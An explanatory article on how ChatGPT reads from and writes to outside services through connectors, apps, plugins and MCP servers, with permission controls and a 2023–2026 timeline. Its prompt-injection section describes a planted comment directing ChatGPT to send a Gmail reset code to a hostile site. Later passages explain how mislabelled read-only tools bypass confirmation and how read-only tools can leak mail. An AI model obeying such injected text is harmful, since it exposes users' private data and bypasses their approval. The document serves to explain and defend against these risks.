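# Write access for ChatGPT through connectors, apps and developer mode

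## How ChatGPT reads from and writes to other services

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. Once a person links it to an outside service, such as Gmail, Google Drive, Slack or a company's customer database, it can look things up there. With many services it can also make changes, such as sending an email, editing a file or updating a customer's record. Developers call looking things up "reading" and making changes "writing". This distinction helps determine when ChatGPT asks the user before acting.

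### Connectors, apps, plugins and the protocol under them

OpenAI called a link of this kind a connector until 18 December 2025, when it opened a public directory of these links and, as Notebookcheck reported, replaced "connectors" with "apps". According to Ammon News, chat connectors became "apps with file search", synced connectors became "apps with sync", and the connectors for deep research, a ChatGPT mode that compiles long reports from many sources, became "apps with deep research". Some apps also show their own interface in the chat, such as a map or a card.

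Since July 2026, ChatGPT has also had plugins. An app connects ChatGPT to an outside service, while a plugin is a package that can hold one or more apps, reusable instructions called skills, or both, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Users who install a plugin must still sign in to any app inside it that requires this. These plugins are unrelated to the "2023 plugins", an early ChatGPT feature with the same name. The older term "connector" still appears in some places, such as one of the web addresses that OpenAI's *Authentication* lists for returning users after sign-in.

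Apps from outside developers exchange messages with ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and call functions offered by other programs. A developer can write one MCP server, and any AI application that follows the standard can use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode* says OpenAI's support helped establish the standard across the industry.

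In MCP, ChatGPT is the client and the program it connects to is the server. A server can offer data, prompt templates and general instructions, but plugins mostly use its tools, according to OpenAI's *MCP server*. A tool is a function with a name, a description and a schema, a formal list of the inputs it accepts.

The server and the service it connects to may have different operators. The payments company Stripe hosts its own MCP server, but a stranger could host another that passes requests on to Stripe. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* advises users to pick the official one. ChatGPT connects only to remote servers, which it reaches over a network. For servers on a private network or a developer's own machine, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a relay called Secure MCP Tunnel. OpenAI reviews apps before listing them in its directory.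 A user or organisation can instead add a custom MCP server by its address. OpenAI doesn't build or verify custom servers, and whoever adds one must first tick a box under a risk warning.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman uses a project-management service called Acme and asks ChatGPT to archive the Riverside project. OpenAI's *Define tools* outlines a server for this kind of service, with tools named `list_projects`, `get_project`, `create_project`, `update_project` and `archive_project`.

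She has to link her Acme account before any of them can access her data. ChatGPT does this with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing the password. ChatGPT fetches a small file from the Acme server that gives the address of Acme's login system and, usually, the available scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as `files:read` or `files:write` in OpenAI's example. ChatGPT then sends her to Acme's login page, where she signs in and consents to the scopes ChatGPT requested. Acme returns a one-time code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an access token that it attaches to its later requests. A technique called PKCE makes the one-time code useless to anyone who intercepts it. ChatGPT also specifies which server the token is for, so that the Acme server can reject tokens meant for other servers.

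On every request, the server must check who issued the token, which server it was issued for, whether it has expired and which scopes it carries. OpenAI tells developers that they, not ChatGPT, are responsible for this check. In a workspace, meaning an organisation's managed ChatGPT account, an administrator's approval of a custom app does not replace it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* specifies that each user must still link their own account if the app uses one.

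ChatGPT's own app permission setting controls when ChatGPT asks the user before it uses an app. People easily confuse this setting with a scope, but it only governs the use of access that the link already provides and grants no access itself. To remove that access, the user has to disconnect the app.

With the account linked, ChatGPT requests the server's list of tools, and the model compares her sentence with their descriptions. It does not know the project's identifier, so the sensible course is to call `list_projects` first, find Riverside in the result, and then produce a call like this one:

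```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "archive_project",
    "arguments": { "project_id": "p-204" }
  }
}
```

The format comes from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026. The `id` numbers the message, `method` marks it as a tool call, and the rest gives the tool and its inputs. A real request also includes metadata on the protocol version and the client.

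The model names a tool and fills in the inputs, and the ChatGPT software sends the request. Before sending it, the software can show her a confirmation, a prompt to approve or refuse that one action. If the call goes ahead, the server checks the inputs and her token, archives the project and returns a result as text, structured data or both. The model reads the result and reports back to her. Errors come back the same way, and the model can correct its inputs and try again. If an app has its own panel in the chat, clicking a button there also creates a request. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes that request as going through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call.

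Nothing in the JSON above marks the call as a write, and a call to `list_projects` has the same structure. Any advance information ChatGPT has about a call's effect comes from the tool's entry in the server's list, the tool's name and inputs, or the surrounding conversation.

The server receives whatever the model puts in the inputs. OpenAI says an app may use relevant context from the conversation and, if the user has Memory switched on, facts ChatGPT has saved about her. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, ChatGPT may also send a rough location and anonymised identifiers for the user and the conversation with a tool call.

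### Prompt injection and browser agents

Results return to the model as text, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text in content the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Language models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions that somebody else has hidden in a web page, an email or a calendar entry. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking her calendar and recent emails. During the search, ChatGPT reads a malicious comment that directs it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website. The attacker only needs to leave text where ChatGPT will read it, such as in a customer-support form or an inbox, and does not need access to her account or control of a server she uses. The user would therefore have to trust everyone whose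 text the tool can return, as well as the tool's developer.

A browser agent is an AI system that reaches outside services by operating web pages, clicking and typing much as a person would. OpenAI's Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas all worked this way. A browser agent can use a website whose owner has never built an MCP server, and once the user has signed in, it can generally do whatever that login allows. The site doesn't give it a list of labelled tools, so it has to work out from the page whether a click will open a message or delete it. A tool call, by contrast, names a function and gives its inputs separately, so ChatGPT can classify the call before it runs. Prompt injection threatens both browser agents and tool-calling systems, since both feed strangers' text to a model.

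### What counts as a write

A read action is a tool call meant only to fetch information. A write action creates, changes, sends or deletes something outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's developer documentation defines this distinction in slightly different ways. Its field definitions describe a read-only tool as one that retrieves or computes information and does not create, update, delete or send data outside the conversation. *Build an MCP server* uses a stricter-sounding test, that the tool *cannot* change state. *Plugin guidelines*, the rules for anything in the public directory, gives the fullest definition. It classifies retrieval, computation and previews as read-only, and it classifies changes to outside systems as writes, along with saving an artifact, starting a job or workflow, queuing work, posting a message, sending an email and uploading a file.

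The author of the server declares on which side a tool falls. MCP provides four true-or-false labels for this, which it calls annotations, and sets the value that a client should assume if the author leaves one out. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes them in a post by the protocol's maintainers:

| Label | What "true" states | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
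| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy or overwrite, and not merely add | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended outside world, such as the web | true |

By default, a tool with no labels is treated as one that may make changes, including destructive ones, and may reach anyone.

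ChatGPT follows this for the most important label, `readOnlyHint`. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, the guide to the setting that first let users call any tool on a custom server, states that ChatGPT respects this label and treats any tool without it as a write action. Write actions require confirmation by default. In *My MCP Tools Were Showing as Write Tools in ChatGPT Dev Mode*, programmer Nick Taylor describes what happened when he left the label off the tools on a server he had built for the blogging site dev.to. The tools only fetched data, but ChatGPT displayed all of them as write tools until he added `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint` to each.

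Besides sparing the user a prompt, the `readOnlyHint` label helps make some tools available to company knowledge, a ChatGPT feature that answers questions from an organisation's own sources. Company knowledge can use read-only tools from an outside developer's server. OpenAI tells developers to provide standard search and fetch tools and to mark any other read-only tools with `readOnlyHint`.

### Who vouches for the label

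Only the person who wrote a custom server vouches for its tool annotations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the documentation for MCP's official C# software kit, goes further and states that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

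When the proposal for the labels was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including titles. The March 2025 version adopted a compromise in which every label is a "hint" that clients treat as untrusted by default. Each client decides how much weight to give a label based on the information it has about the server.

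OpenAI's rule is in tension with this requirement, because it adds prompts when a label is missing but accepts a label that is present. Taylor, who was honest but forgot the label, got too many prompts, while a dishonest author who writes `readOnlyHint: true` gets fewer. The rule can be reconciled with the specification if the user made the server trusted by entering its address and accepting the warning. Model Context Protocol's maintainers report that most clients do treat installation as the only signal of trust. This reading satisfies the letter of the requirement, but the only check on the label is then the judgement of a user who usually cannot see the server's code.

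OpenAI acknowledges that write actions can occur even when the server has tagged the action as read-only. A tool called `get_report`, for example, can delete the report. The harm to the user depends on who is at fault.

If a user has given the operator of a hostile server access to her files, the operator can delete them at any time without waiting for ChatGPT to call a tool, so a confirmation in ChatGPT can't prevent the deletion. Falsely labeling a tool as read-only helps the operator in another way, because ChatGPT then calls the tool without asking her to confirm. Each call sends the server new inputs from her conversation, and each result can carry new injected instructions. OpenAI doesn't control what the server does next. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* notes that server-side code faces no network restrictions beyond those of its own host.

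An operator who means no harm may still mislabel a tool that changes records as read-only, and this is perhaps a more common problem than a malicious operator. An outsider with no connection to the operator can then plant an instruction in an email, and ChatGPT may carry out the change without the confirmation that a correct label would have triggered.

Some safeguards do not depend on the author's annotations being accurate. For the public directory, OpenAI runs an automated review that can flag wrong annotations. In a workspace, ChatGPT keeps a frozen snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved, so a server cannot silently replace their definitions. The snapshot does not freeze the code behind those definitions, so a tool such as `get_report` can still start to behave differently. By late 2026, ChatGPT also considers the context of an action when deciding whether to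 ask the user, so the annotation is one of several inputs.

There is still a reasonable case for using labels. If ChatGPT distrusted every label, it would ask for approval before each search of a custom server, and people who approve dozens of harmless searches a day are unlikely to keep reading the prompts. The maintainers advise client developers to use annotations for the user's convenience and to rely on deterministic controls, such as network rules or a sandbox, for safety guarantees.

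### Hard cases

Even with an honest and careful author, the line between reading and writing does not fall where a user might expect.

**A search that carries private text.** Suppose ChatGPT searches a custom server for a phrase that includes the user's salary. The search changes no records, and the directory's rules class it as retrieval, so the tool is read-only. OpenAI also says that a read-only tool does not send data outside the conversation, which seems to rule out this search. OpenAI cannot mean that literally, because every tool that takes input from the conversation would then be a write tool. Its risk guidance separately lists leaks of sensitive information through *read* actions as a danger, because a malicious server can log the query.

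Data can leak without a prompt injection. OpenAI describes a flight-booking server whose read action looks up a schedule but requires inputs that include a summary of the conversation, the user's annual income and her home address. The action is correctly labeled as a read, but the server receives this data as soon as ChatGPT calls it. The directory's rules forbid such inputs. With a custom server, the user has to notice them herself, so the MCP specification recommends that clients show her the inputs before making the call.

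OpenAI adds that if the developer is honest and labels tools correctly, the risk of a leak through read actions is "likely minimal". That seems right for a tool confined to one private account, but too optimistic for a read-only tool that fetches any web address it is given. Even with an honest server, such a tool can leak private text by requesting an attacker's page with the text included in the address. `openWorldHint` flags tools with arbitrary destinations, but it is separate from `readOnlyHint`, and a tool can accurately carry both.

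Drafting an email and sending one are both writes. A draft is saved in the mailbox, so the directory's rules don't count creating one as read-only, even though only the user can see it. The two actions differ in `destructiveHint` because a new draft only adds something, while the rules class an irreversible send with deletions and cancellations.

OAuth permissions may not separate drafting from sending. Google's list of Gmail permissions has one scope for viewing mail, `gmail.readonly`, and another, `gmail.compose`, for both managing drafts and sending. An app that requests `gmail.compose` to save drafts therefore receives a token that can also send mail. After that, the only safeguards against sending a draft are which tools the server exposes, which of them ChatGPT calls, and any confirmation step.

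Marking a message as read changes its state, so a tool that does this is a write tool, even if the change seems trivial. Whether it is also destructive is less clear. The directory's rules allow `destructiveHint: false` only for writes that add something without destructive or irreversible effects, and being able to undo an action does not by itself justify "false". Marking a message as read replaces one value with another and adds nothing, so a strict reviewer could call it an overwrite. Most people would find that excessive, but someone could miss an important message because it no longer shows as new.

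A tool that marks a message as read when it opens it is hard to classify, because it is meant for retrieval but also changes something. OpenAI's test is whether a tool *can* change state, so this one counts as a write, and the directory's rules also forbid hidden side effects. Applied strictly, though, the test would leave almost no read-only tools, since almost any server logs lookups. Developers have to decide which changes count, and the workable line is probably whether a change would lead the user or anyone else to act differently.

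**Updates that trigger other actions.** A sales assistant asks ChatGPT to set a customer's status to "closed". The tool changes one field, its author has described it accurately, and ChatGPT treats it as a write. But her company has configured its database so that "closed" triggers a final invoice and a farewell email to the customer. `readOnlyHint` is still correct, because the directory's rules count starting a workflow as a write. However, neither the label nor the description covers the invoice or the email, because the author of a general-purpose server can't know what each company has configured a field to trigger. A confirmation that shows only the field's new value is accurate, but she can't tell from it that she is also approving the invoice and the email.

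OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on 29 September that events in a connected app can start an automation in ChatGPT, including new Gmail messages, new messages in a Slack channel and activity on GitHub pull requests. One user's ChatGPT could therefore post to Slack and start a task in a colleague's ChatGPT, which has different linked accounts. The task stays within the colleague's permissions and pauses if an action needs approval, but the first user approved only the Slack message.

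### What "read-only" guarantees

If a tool's author is honest and competent, the label shows only that calling the tool will not change anything that matters in the service behind it. This is useful because it means the call will not directly delete a folder or email the wrong client.

A read-only label does not mean that a tool can't leak information or that its results are safe to read. A read-only tool that returns strangers' emails is one of the most likely ways for an injected instruction to reach the model. The danger then depends on what else is connected. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Read-only tools can supply all three. If one tool searches a user's mail, which is both private data and untrusted content, and another fetches web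 addresses, together they can send the mail to an attacker, even though both are correctly labeled read-only. Model Context Protocol's maintainers make the same point about a tool called `search_emails`, whose safety they say depends on which other tools the model has.

OAuth enforces read-only access more firmly than a label does, because the service that owns the data applies the limit. If a token carries only `gmail.readonly`, Google will refuse to send mail with it, whatever the tool's label and even if an injected instruction leads the model to try. This protection can be weaker when an intermediary server uses its own broad credentials to act for many callers, because the limit then depends on the server checking who is making each request. A server that fails to check may use its access for someone who lacks it, which security engineers call the confused-deputy problem. The Agentic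 AI Foundation therefore advises developers to limit the server's own token to what its tools need and to keep write paths separate from read paths.

A user can be sure that ChatGPT cannot send email from her Gmail account if none of the apps she has linked to the account has a scope that allows sending. However, no Gmail scope can guarantee that the email ChatGPT reads stays private. She would have to check whether any other tool in the conversation could send it elsewhere.

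## How access widened from reading to writing, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT began working with outside services in 2023, two years before the read-only connectors that usually open histories of its write access. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which it said could help ChatGPT "access up-to-date information, run computations, or use third-party services". People on a waiting list got them first. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, a beta began rolling out to all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan.

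Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose, followed on 6 November 2023. Their makers could add custom actions, which send requests to an outside service.

Both the 2023 plugins and custom actions could change data as well as read it. They sent requests to an outside developer's code, which could place an order as easily as return a price. OpenAI's release notes don't record which plugins changed data, so they don't show how common this was.

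When OpenAI introduced read-only connectors in 2025, custom actions were still in use and were not limited to reading. In January 2026 OpenAI let GPTs with custom actions run on newer models, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). OpenAI now plans to replace custom GPTs with plugins, and its standard retirement date for the affected Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026.

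### Reading only, May to August 2025

The first connector, launched on 8 May 2025, let deep research read code and documents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. OpenAI offered it worldwide on Team, the workspace plan it renamed Business that August. Subscribers to Plus and Pro, the most expensive personal plan, could at first use it only outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Connectors for SharePoint, OneDrive and Dropbox followed within a week.

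On 4 June OpenAI extended the beta to eleven services, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and the sales database HubSpot. On the same day Pro users and workspaces gained support for custom MCP servers, again only for deep research. In a workspace, only an administrator could add one.

ChatGPT's own software, not MCP, limited these servers to reading. OpenAI originally required custom servers to offer a search tool and a fetch tool, but has since dropped that requirement. Deep research still uses custom servers only to read.

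Over the summer, read access spread from deep research to ordinary chat. Custom servers became available in chat on 24 July for Pro users and workspaces. Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts reached Pro users on 12 August, Plus users a day later and all workspaces by the end of the month. Deep research users had to select a connector for each request, but in chat, once a user had enabled Gmail, ChatGPT consulted it whenever that seemed relevant. Users could not yet send email this way.

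ChatGPT could already act outside the chat through ChatGPT agent, the browser agent that OpenAI released to Plus, Pro and Team on 17 July. The agent could read connected email and documents and also fill in web forms. A Plus subscriber in late August could therefore have had ChatGPT read a message through a read-only connector and act on it through a web page.

### Writing starts with custom servers

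ChatGPT first gained write access through servers that OpenAI had not reviewed. In September 2025, OpenAI launched developer mode for Plus and Pro users, which let ChatGPT take write actions through custom MCP servers. VentureBeat covered the launch at the time, but OpenAI's release notes for personal plans have no entry for it.

Workspaces received the same ability as a beta on 17 October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the change log for that plan, suggested using it to start workflows, create project tasks and update a customer database. Plus users could add a server and approve its write actions on their own, but in a workspace an administrator had to review and publish a connector before colleagues could use it. From 6 November, Enterprise and Edu administrators could also switch off individual actions, for example to let a connector read but not write.

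The connectors that OpenAI did review gained write access more slowly. On 24 November it released a batch built by partners, including Stripe and the project-management service Monday.com, but these connectors only fetched content. Nine days later, a connector from Atlassian let Plus, Pro and workspace users ask ChatGPT to create issues in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, and trigger workflows. Some of the interactive apps that workspaces had received on 13 November could arguably write too, since Canva could turn a user's outline into a presentation. But Jira is the first service for which OpenAI's notes explicitly list write actions.

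These dates show when OpenAI itself offered write access to a service, but users could often get it sooner. For example, someone with developer mode could in principle have sent Gmail messages from ChatGPT in September 2025 by adding a custom server that passed requests on to Gmail. The official route came in 2026, and far more people could use it because they didn't need their own server.

On 18 December OpenAI opened the app directory and invited outside developers to submit apps for review. Until then it had chosen which connectors to release and had released them in batches. Which services were available now depended largely on which developers submitted apps and passed review.

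The table gives the main steps. "Workspaces" means Business, Enterprise and Edu.

| Date | What ChatGPT could newly do | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2025 | Read GitHub in deep research | Team; Plus and Pro outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK |
| 4 June 2025 | Read Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and others in deep research | Plus, Pro, workspaces |
| 4 June 2025 | Read from custom MCP servers in deep research | Pro, workspaces |
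| 24 July 2025 | Read from custom MCP servers in ordinary chat | Pro, workspaces |
| 12 August 2025 | Read Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts in ordinary chat | Pro; Plus on 13 August; workspaces by 28 August |
| September 2025 | Write through custom MCP servers, in developer mode | Plus, Pro |
| 17 October 2025 | Write through custom MCP servers | Workspaces |
| 3 December 2025 | Create Jira issues and trigger Jira workflows | Plus, Pro, workspaces |
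| 18 December 2025 | Use apps from a public directory open to outside developers | All logged-in users, with differences by plan and region |
| 13 March 2026 | Draft Outlook email, create Google documents and spreadsheets, set up meetings | Workspaces |
| 27 March 2026 | Write to Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox, where supported | Personal plans, workspaces |
| 8 April 2026 | Send email from shared Outlook mailboxes and change shared calendars | Personal plans, workspaces |
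| 8 June 2026 | Send Gmail and Outlook email from the chat | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| 9 July 2026 | Carry out long tasks across apps with ChatGPT Work; install plugins from a new directory | Work: Pro, Enterprise and Edu first, then Plus and Business |
| 25 August 2026 | Start a task when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | Plus, Pro; Enterprise and Edu if an administrator allows it |
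| 29 September 2026 | Keep working between conversations, as a "dot" | Pro, Business Premium; Enterprise as a beta |
| 27 October 2026 | Search iCloud Mail and update iCloud Calendar | All plans |

### Whether Plus and Pro kept full access to custom servers

OpenAI's documents conflict on which accounts can write through a custom server. As of June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide listed developer mode as available on the web to Pro, Plus, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts, with "all tools, both read and write". This matches the launch reports from September 2025. But according to an OpenAI help article current in November 2026, only Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts get full MCP support, while Pro users can connect custom servers "with read/fetch permissions". The article does not mention Plus.

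One explanation is that OpenAI withdrew write access from personal plans between June and November. It could have changed the rules in July, when it rebuilt this part of ChatGPT and replaced the app directory with plugins.

The other explanation is that nobody updated the sentence about Pro. It answers a question about the "full MCP beta", although OpenAI had removed the beta label from app creation in May 2026. It also closely matches what Pro users had in the summer of 2025, before developer mode existed. The loss of write access does not appear in the release notes for personal plans through the end of October 2026, though they include retirements as minor as a preset tone called "Nerdy".

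That last point is weak evidence, because the same notes didn't mention the arrival of developer mode either. The help article also states the restriction twice, in its answer about Pro and in its opening statement of who can use the feature. The article describes the new Plugins page, so OpenAI must have revised it since July.

Plus and Pro users therefore had full write access to custom servers from September 2025 until at least June 2026. For late 2026, the newer article is the better guide to OpenAI's policy, which gives Pro users read access but doesn't commit to any access for Plus users. Only a test with a Pro account would show whether ChatGPT actually blocks write calls. The disagreement concerns only custom servers. Plus and Pro users can still send email, for example, through the apps in OpenAI's directory.

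According to the same article, however, anyone whose account and workspace allow it can now add a custom server from the Plugins page without first turning on developer mode. In 2025, users had to find that setting among the advanced options, and its name suggested that it was meant for developers. Users now acknowledge a risk warning for each server instead. In Business workspaces, only administrators and owners can add servers, while Enterprise and Edu administrators can also give selected members permission.

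### More services

Most of the write access that OpenAI added in spring 2026 was for services that ChatGPT could already read. On 11 March, for example, OpenAI changed the permission scopes that the Microsoft apps request, and on 13 March it released write actions that let ChatGPT draft Outlook emails and set up meetings. ChatGPT did not use the new scopes for writing until someone enabled these actions, so an organisation might need two approvals, one from whoever manages its Microsoft accounts and one from its ChatGPT administrator. Google's apps gained similar actions, also on 13 March, including creating documents and spreadsheets.

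OpenAI announced those actions only in its notes for workspaces. In the notes for personal plans, the first entry that explicitly mentions writing is dated 27 March and covers the file stores Box and Dropbox, the note-taking service Notion and the issue tracker Linear. People who had already linked these apps had to reconnect them to get the new actions, which gave them another chance to see what they were granting.

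From 8 April 2026, ChatGPT could send plain-text email from a shared Outlook mailbox, such as a support team's, if the user had the right Microsoft permissions and gave the exact address. This was two months before June, the date often given for when ChatGPT could first send email. It could also mark shared mail as read or move it, and create, cancel or delete events on shared calendars. Mistakes affect colleagues who may not use ChatGPT, because a wrongly deleted event disappears from everybody's calendar and a badly worded reply goes out in the whole team's name.

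The 8 June release let anyone on Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise who had connected Gmail or Outlook send email from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT creates a draft and the user chooses to send it without leaving the conversation. ChatGPT had first read Gmail a little over a year earlier, for deep research.

Smaller additions continued through the year:

- On 19 June, Enterprise and Edu workspaces could let ChatGPT join Slack channels, create reminders, upload files and edit a user's Slack profile.
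- On 20 August, ChatGPT's desktop app gained a plugin for Apple Messages, which can read, search and send texts on recent Macs.
- On 3 September, OpenAI added a OneNote plugin that creates and updates notes, and a Zendesk plugin that prepares replies to support tickets.
- On 27 October, users on every plan could connect iCloud, search their mail and update calendar events.

OpenAI kept some connections read-only. The personal finance feature it launched on 15 May connects to bank and investment accounts, but OpenAI states that ChatGPT cannot use it to move money, pay bills, place trades or file taxes. OpenAI told administrators on 1 September that the plugin for Epic, a system of hospital patient records, is also read-only. A wrong change to financial or patient data could do great harm, although a leak would be serious too.

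In 2026 OpenAI cut back one form of read access, the synced connectors that copied an organisation's files into an index in advance so that ChatGPT could search them faster. In August it retired the versions that individual users had authorised, and by October it had retired those that administrators managed. It directed workspaces to apps that look up information when asked.

ChatGPT also gained ways to write without connectors or custom servers. Since May 2026 it has been able to edit the open spreadsheet from a sidebar in Excel and Google Sheets. PowerPoint followed in July and Word in September. Since 31 August, ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have been able to use tools that a website provides through a technique called WebMCP. When the user opens the page in the desktop app's built-in browser, ChatGPT finds the page's tools without a separate connection. A browser agent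 can then call a named function on the site, much as it would through an app, so browser agents and connectors differ less than they did in 2025.

### More people and more accounts

OpenAI usually gave new abilities to paying users first. GitHub, Gmail and developer mode all began on paid plans, and sending email from the chat still required a paid plan when OpenAI introduced it. On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Work was not available on the Free plan or on Go, a cheaper paid plan.

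Free users got some ways to make changes. Apps have been open to every logged-in user since December 2025, though what the apps can do varies by plan and region. The spreadsheet sidebar came with limited free use, and the iCloud plugin can update calendars on every plan. Since 10 August 2026, anyone has also been able to find a restaurant table in ChatGPT and select a time to book it, through OpenTable, Resy or Yelp depending on the country.

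ChatGPT also became able to use more accounts in a single conversation. On 28 August, OpenAI let paying users connect several Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts accounts at once, and on 17 September it extended this to other plugins and to all plans. A user can now have ChatGPT compare her work calendar with her private one. But if both mailboxes are available in one chat, a summary of a private email can end up in a message from the work account, which couldn't happen when only one account was connected.

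Since 29 September, team owners in Enterprise workspaces have been able to enable an approved connection for a whole team, so members no longer each have to link their own account. According to OpenAI, the connected account then determines what information a task can access and what actions it can take.

Suppose an administrator connects a project tracker through an account that can edit every project, and a team uses that connection for its weekly report. A junior member whose own login can edit only two projects may now be working with a task that can edit all of them. The task might never edit the others, and workspace permissions still apply, but the service no longer applies her personal limits because the requests come from the shared account. Choosing that account's permissions carefully is therefore more important than it was when each person used their own account.

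### Actions that no message starts

Until 2025, ChatGPT acted only when somebody typed something. OpenAI began to change this on 14 January 2025 with a beta of scheduled tasks, which let Plus, Pro and Team users set reminders and recurring requests. On 25 September it gave Pro users a preview of Pulse, which did research overnight and delivered a daily set of summaries. Both features produced something for the user to read, and OpenAI did not present either as a way to change records elsewhere.

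Workspace agents, which OpenAI began rolling out to Business and Enterprise on 22 April 2026, combined schedules with write access. An organisation builds an agent once for a repeated job, connects it to apps such as Google Drive and Slack, and shares it with staff. OpenAI told Business customers that the agent can also use custom MCP servers and run on a schedule. An agent could take an action in the company's tools at nine every Monday without anyone opening ChatGPT, provided its builder had allowed that action to run unattended.

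Personal users followed in stages. From 17 June, scheduled tasks could check connected apps for changes and notify the user when there was something to report. Each task could run at most once an hour. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released on 9 July for longer jobs, could run tasks once, on a repeating schedule or in response to a trigger.

On 25 August OpenAI introduced tasks that start from a webhook, a message that one service sends to another as soon as something happens. ChatGPT no longer had to keep checking for a new Gmail message, a post in a chosen Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request, which is a proposed change to code, and could respond when one occurred. OpenAI's example was drafting next steps after a client leaves feedback in Slack. Plus and Pro users got these tasks immediately, but Free and Go users did not. Enterprise and Edu members needed an administrator to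 enable them.

Triggering tasks by event rather than by schedule matters for security because it lets people outside the conversation influence when ChatGPT runs, as well as what it reads. The user picks the time of a scheduled task, so a stranger's email has to wait until the next run. With a Gmail trigger, that email can itself start the task, although the sender still doesn't control the instructions the user wrote.

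The automations introduced on 29 September went beyond those three services, because any supported plugin can start one through MCP events, which let a server report a change. A plugin's developer can add triggers for a service that OpenAI has never worked with. On the same day, Enterprise teams gained shared tasks, which several people can maintain. A shared task can, for instance, post a weekly update to an approved Slack channel.

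Dots, which OpenAI calls "always-on agents", went furthest of that day's releases. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. The dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. The model chooses most of the steps and their timing, whereas the user decides in advance what a scheduled task will run and when. At launch, OpenAI offered dots to adults on Pro and Business Premium, except Pro users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, and offered a beta to Enterprise customers.

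On 28 October OpenAI began letting Pro users in the United States text their dot by phone, with the same memory and plugins as in the app. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) that OpenAI opened dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, and that a dot can send email and make purchases through any accounts its user has connected.

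## When ChatGPT has to ask before it acts

Two settings determine whether ChatGPT can send an email without asking first. One turns the sending action on or off, and the other, the app permission, determines whether ChatGPT must ask before using it. For example, if a workspace administrator turns off sending in the Outlook app, a member can't send the email from ChatGPT even if she would approve it.

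OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes these and app access (who in a workspace may use an app) as separate controls, so loosening one does not loosen the others.

### Which actions start switched on

Personal accounts have no administrator, so when users connect an app and grant its scopes, they largely decide when ChatGPT has to ask before it acts. Workspaces have defaults, which OpenAI has set differently from one release to the next.

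| Date | What OpenAI released | Default in Business | Default in Enterprise and Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2026 | Write actions in the Google and Microsoft apps | Off | Off |
| 25 March 2026 | New actions in a combined Google Drive app | On | Off |
| 27 March 2026 | Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps with new write actions | Apps on, write actions unclear | Off |
| 22 April 2026 | Workspace agents | On | Off in Enterprise |

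The Google Drive release on 25 March combined the separate Docs, Sheets and Slides apps into one. The write actions that OpenAI had released on 13 March, switched off, included creating documents and spreadsheets. OpenAI didn't tell Business customers which of the new Drive actions could write, but their workspaces probably now had some of the same abilities switched on. Administrators who wanted to keep writing off now had to change the settings, whereas on 13 March they hadn't needed to do anything. Members who had already connected Google's apps had to reconnect before they could use the new actions, so existing connections didn't change automatically.

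OpenAI's wording for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox is less clear. It told Business customers that it would enable these apps automatically, but also that administrators could review the actions "to enable those aligned to their workspace needs", which suggests that at least some actions were initially disabled.

OpenAI doesn't explain why Business and Enterprise differ. One plausible reason is that large organisations employ people to vet software before staff use it, while a firm of ten may have nobody who opens the administrator's page. The Business default saves such a firm some work, but it also switches actions on in the workspaces least likely to review them.

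OpenAI has since loosened the defaults for Enterprise and Edu workspaces a little. In July 2026, all plugins and apps were off by default in those workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, a partly Malay copy of the administrators' guide. By November, new Enterprise and Edu workspaces had a selected set of apps on by default, but OpenAI left existing and healthcare workspaces unchanged. The new Drive actions are still off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces.

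Administrators change these defaults through action control, which sets what each app may do. Since April 2026, they have been able to allow all of an app's actions, only its read actions, or a custom selection. They can also choose in advance whether ChatGPT enables any action the developer adds later, enables it only if it is a read action, or leaves it off until an administrator has reviewed it.

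"Disable new actions" leaves every existing write action on, so it doesn't stop ChatGPT from writing. If an administrator allows only today's read actions but lets ChatGPT enable all new ones, the developer's next release could add a working delete action. Some apps have no action control, so the administrator has to accept everything they do or disable them.

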